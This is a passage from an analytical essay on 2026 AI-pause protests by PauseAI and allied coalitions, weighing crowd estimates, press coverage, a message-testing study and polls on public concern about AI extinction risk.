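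Foot's article is a fair example of a mixed account. It gives most of its space to one campaigner, as Euronews had in 2023. Its unnamed sceptics suggest that the warnings could be a marketing ploy or a move in the rivalry between America and China. But Foot put the marketing theory to Miller, who called the suspicion understandable and said he wished it were a hoax. Unlike Euronews, Foot also had a government response to report. Louise Haigh, deputy to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, had said the same day that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of the technology.

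Extinction estimates became less accurate as they were repeated. Foot refers to a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade". If this was Hubinger's estimate, the article shortened its timeframe from ten years to a little over four. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) attributes the warning to "scientists" in its headline, but its summary mentions one Anthropic researcher. In 2023 PauseAI had presented vague survey answers as extinction forecasts, and by 2026 journalists were making similar mistakes on their own.

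Some American coverage was much less friendly. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), published on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, looked at events in San Francisco, Poland and OpenAI's office in Bellevue, and put "protests" in quotation marks. It is reasonable to ask who funds PauseAI Global, the international organisation that had so far provided PauseAI UK's money. But anyone manufacturing a panic would presumably have wanted larger crowds. About two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

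A San Francisco march in July had drawn a larger crowd, which the novelist Robin Sloan estimated in the low hundreds in *Stop AI march*. He admired the marching band but wondered who had paid for it.

### The American walkout

A new organisation called Irreplaceable, not PauseAI, held the largest American action of the autumn, a national walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had founded the group, which launched only in August. Activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026).

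About two dozen people joined the "AI freeze" walkout outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City. If those two crowds were typical, between one and two thousand people took part in total, though the number may have been higher because rallies in New York or Los Angeles could have been much larger.

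The listed partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include a nurses' union, the Women's March, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, but not PauseAI. In the United States, the PauseAI name belongs to PauseAI US, which operates independently of the other national groups.

The page also shows how far the extinction argument had spread. Irreplaceable's own complaints are about stolen work, lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate, but above them the page quotes Hubinger, Coxon, Amodei and Altman on the danger of the technology they have worked on. A coalition formed around other problems was opening with extinction, and it could rely on who was giving the warnings without having to argue that they were right. The placards in San Francisco were about more familiar things: "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

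### Two marches to Downing Street

PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November to demand a pause and an international treaty. About a thousand people took part, most of them young, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

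On 5 December Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led another march along the same route. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported "hundreds" of demonstrators behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and put attendance at PauseAI's November march at around 1,000.

Neither article names anyone who counted the crowds. Mills writes for a small AI news site, and the Caracas paper is unlikely to be an authority on events in central London, so both totals are weaker evidence than the February estimate, which came with an explanation of how the organisers reached it. A thousand is still plausible, because doubling every seven months from 300 would have given about 700 by late November, and PauseAI had received a lot of publicity in September. But if tens of thousands really had signed up by mid-September, only a small fraction of them marched.

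If the figures are roughly right, they are evidence against the idea that a broader coalition draws a bigger crowd. Pull The Plug had invited anyone with a concern about AI to *Let People Control AI*. The announcement covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environment, but did not mention extinction. PauseAI made a single demand and apparently drew more people. However, two marches are weak evidence, and some supporters may not have wanted to attend marches on two Saturdays in two weeks.

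The press was also writing about a broader movement. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a long feature in a British magazine, is about scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. WIRED's 2023 headline was about a group campaigning against human extinction, but Huck's doesn't name a group or a particular danger. The December marchers carried placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us", which could refer to jobs, democracy or human survival.

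## Whether a message about extinction wins public support

PauseAI has campaigned mainly on extinction since 2023, while the coalitions that protested in October and December 2026 formed around more familiar worries such as jobs. The most direct comparison of the two approaches favours the coalitions' approach. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on Americans, who found the ones about extinction the least compelling.

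### Eighteen messages

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people across the United States each answered 15 online questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative.

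This method, called MaxDiff (short for maximum difference scaling), makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important. Respondents answered 15,945 questions, making two picks in each. Each respondent saw any given message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), usually alongside different messages.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was worst or second-worst in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says the message came last "across all demographics". The result among young people matters to PauseAI because most of the people on its November 2026 march were reportedly young.

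Each theme's score also depends on only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which somebody says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but this example suggests that wording can matter a lot, so a better-written message about extinction might still score higher.

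### Why extinction might put people off

The paper offers three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe, so they dismiss the message. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. If AI helps build better AI, progress could speed up in a way that feels unrealistic until it happens. The third is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

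The results fit the third explanation best. If thoughts of death were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. Messages about children should also have done badly, yet people in focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers whose suicides had been in the news in connection with chatbots. Misjudging exponential growth should also weaken warnings about jobs, because most of the jobs that AI might take still exist. The researchers concede that they borrowed these theories from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

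They also address an obvious counterexample, the campaign against nuclear weapons. The 1983 film *The Day After* affected public opinion even though it was about mass death in a nuclear war. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. This is plausible, but it implies that the public's reaction to AI could change quickly after a first disaster.

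### What the ranking leaves out

MaxDiff measures relative preference, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. When pollsters ask about each worry separately, the differences are small. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships.

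The message test did not require people to sign anything or go anywhere, and the focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning theme would get people to a protest. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. People who advise on communication benefit professionally from finding that campaigners have been communicating badly. But these authors take the risk of extinction seriously and want governments to prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction look like a weak message.

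The authors say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they don't expect the same of everyone else, because people who already work on AI safety are unusual in responding this way. A small protest group could still start a movement without persuading the average person, because its first few hundred members will be unusual people anyway.

Benjamin Schmidt, a PauseAI organiser in Germany, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics because he feared an AI that people could not control, according to *PauseAI*, a September 2026 article in Walsroder Zeitung about why worry over AI brings so few people onto the streets. A survey of 1,063 ordinary Americans could easily miss people like him, and it can't show whether a message about jobs would have recruited somebody equally committed.

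### What happens when people read about it

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. It split them into seven groups of 50 and gave each group one article or video about the danger from AI. Before and after reading or watching it, participants named three events that might cause human extinction within a century, estimated how likely AI was to cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

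All seven items had an effect. The Economist's article made 52% of its readers more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 48% for items from CNBC and CNN and for a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. The figure for the two Fox News items was about 30%. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of the risk the most, by 11 percentage points, and the smallest rises were around 4 points. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

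The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. The Observatory may be right, but the items also differed in length, argument and the fame of the people in them. In a group of 50, the difference between 52% and 48% is two people.

The bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group, since all 350 participants saw something about AI and extinction. People who answer a question about extinction, read an article about AI and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers are looking for. The Observatory also measured only short-term effects and acknowledges that it doesn't know how long they last.

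A simpler comparison avoids the guessing problem. Before seeing any news item, 6.9% of participants in the Observatory's first study, in December 2022, named AI as a possible cause of extinction. In the April 2023 study, 12.3% did. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%. ChatGPT became famous between the two studies, so news coverage may well have caused the rise, though the studies questioned different people.

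These findings are compatible with the message test. A person can become more worried after reading an article about extinction and still choose a message about jobs when shown both. Campaigners who can get people to hear a full argument should give more weight to the findings on articles, while those whose audience will only glance at a placard should give more weight to the message test.

### Many people worry, but few put it first

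Among American liberals, concern about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Trippenbach and colleagues' November 2025 statement that they saw no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks is therefore out of date. The result is mixed for PauseAI, which wants support from across the political spectrum. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

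In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents. The poll also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, which is close to PauseAI's demand, while 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

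Survey wording affects figures like these. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a neutral answer when one is offered, but that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 37% chose the neutral answer, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

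Voters ranked other issues above AI before the November midterm elections. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led their priorities, according to Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports another survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI. It also cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. This supports the Seismic Foundation's view that people respond to what is close to them. A politician will also notice a planning dispute sooner than a worry that voters mention only when a pollster asks.

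### The politician who agrees and does nothing

PauseAI believes it is needed because people can worry about AI without making it a priority. In a mid-2026 fundraising appeal, its leaders described an expert who briefs a member of the European Parliament on catastrophic risk. The politician believes the expert but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and no voters have written in about the issue. PauseAI hopes to organise such voters into a constituency that politicians can count and that will remember the issue at the next election.

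The group says this happened at its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. This is only one conversation, and asking for more public support can also be a polite way to refuse. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues share the premise that politicians rarely take on an industry over an issue voters rank low. They disagree with PauseAI about how to get voters to rank the issue higher.

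Their plan is to mobilise people over jobs and children first. Outrage about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and governments could later use these rules against catastrophic risks. The researchers admit that the process might stall at age limits for chatbots. None of the measures they list is a pause, so PauseAI would have to hope that people who joined over jobs or children would stay to support a much more drastic solution to a different problem.

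PauseAI has started to test whether fears about employment can start a conversation about extinction, through its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job". In France, the campaign led to simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and, by the group's estimate, more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers. That is respectable for an organisation that had spent under $600,000 worldwide since 2023. But these figures don't measure how many people joined because they were worried about their jobs and then came to support a pause.

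The choice of message may matter less than either side thinks. PauseAI cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in the American civil rights movement. Everybody who applied believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising. This matches what the American organiser noticed about who turned up.

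### Protest without a consensus

Some critics think PauseAI is copying the climate movement without understanding why it worked. Climate protesters can point to a scientific consensus that AI protesters lack. One critic compared the group's efforts to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century, and predicted that people who block an AI company's office will look like prophets of doom.

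The critic is right that there is no consensus, but protesters have won without one. In the late 1990s, campaigners against genetically modified crops had no scientific consensus behind them and often worked in small groups. Opposition to the crops in Britain rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999, and Europe then stopped approving new ones for about three years. The campaigners had help that PauseAI lacks, including Green parties in government and countries that could impose bans on their own. Mad cow disease had also shaken people's trust in food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. The case shows that small protests can work, but it doesn't show that the protesters are right.

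Another critic, who considers work on AI safety a moral priority, called PauseAI's protests juvenile and said the protesters had called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When others asked for evidence, the critic shared a video of people chanting that OpenAI and Anthropic "suck" and that Amodei was "reckless", and admitted the mistake. Another commenter thought "reckless" was fairly tame for a protest, which seems right. The critic also argued that a pause makes sense only for people who think extinction is extremely likely. A supporter asked in reply what risk of death anyone should accept for a chance at utopia. It is a good question, and many people would find a 10% risk too high, but the supporter was assuming that a pause would remove the risk.

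### What a coalition does to the message

Critics of coalitions worry that allies will change what a campaign is about. Artists, environmentalists and opponents of big technology companies might together campaign for rules on image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or for rules that strengthen the largest companies.

One participant in the February 2026 march was attending their first protest because they believed superintelligence would kill everyone. Extinction was mentioned, but one speaker attacked monopolies and another complained that nuclear reactors would power data centres. The overall mood seemed to be generic hostility to big technology companies. The participant might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group they dislike. A coalition can therefore lose some of the committed people whom the extinction message is good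 at recruiting.

A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was meant for journalists and the general public, not for people who already worry about superintelligence. The volunteer thought that the larger crowd justified diluting the message a little, and that fear of losing power over one's own life leads naturally to fear of losing control of AI. Another marcher estimated from sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought roughly three people for every one from PauseAI. If so, PauseAI gained a much bigger audience, but most of those people had come for Pull the Plug's message.

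The two sides also describe the discussion after the march differently. PauseAI says that people who had come because of present harms came to agree on a pause of their own accord. The participant remembers that extinction was the first item in a long list of concerns, and that everyone at one table could agree that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. Neither account is ideal evidence, because PauseAI was asking for donations when it gave its version and the participant admits to having mostly stopped listening after the WhatsApp button came up.

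In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) is less worried about where public involvement might lead. Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, thinks that too little regulation would be far worse than too much, and that badly designed rules will often slow AI down by accident. Someone who wants a pause would have little reason to object to that. But some bad rules, such as a law letting people hide the WhatsApp button, would not slow the race to superintelligence.
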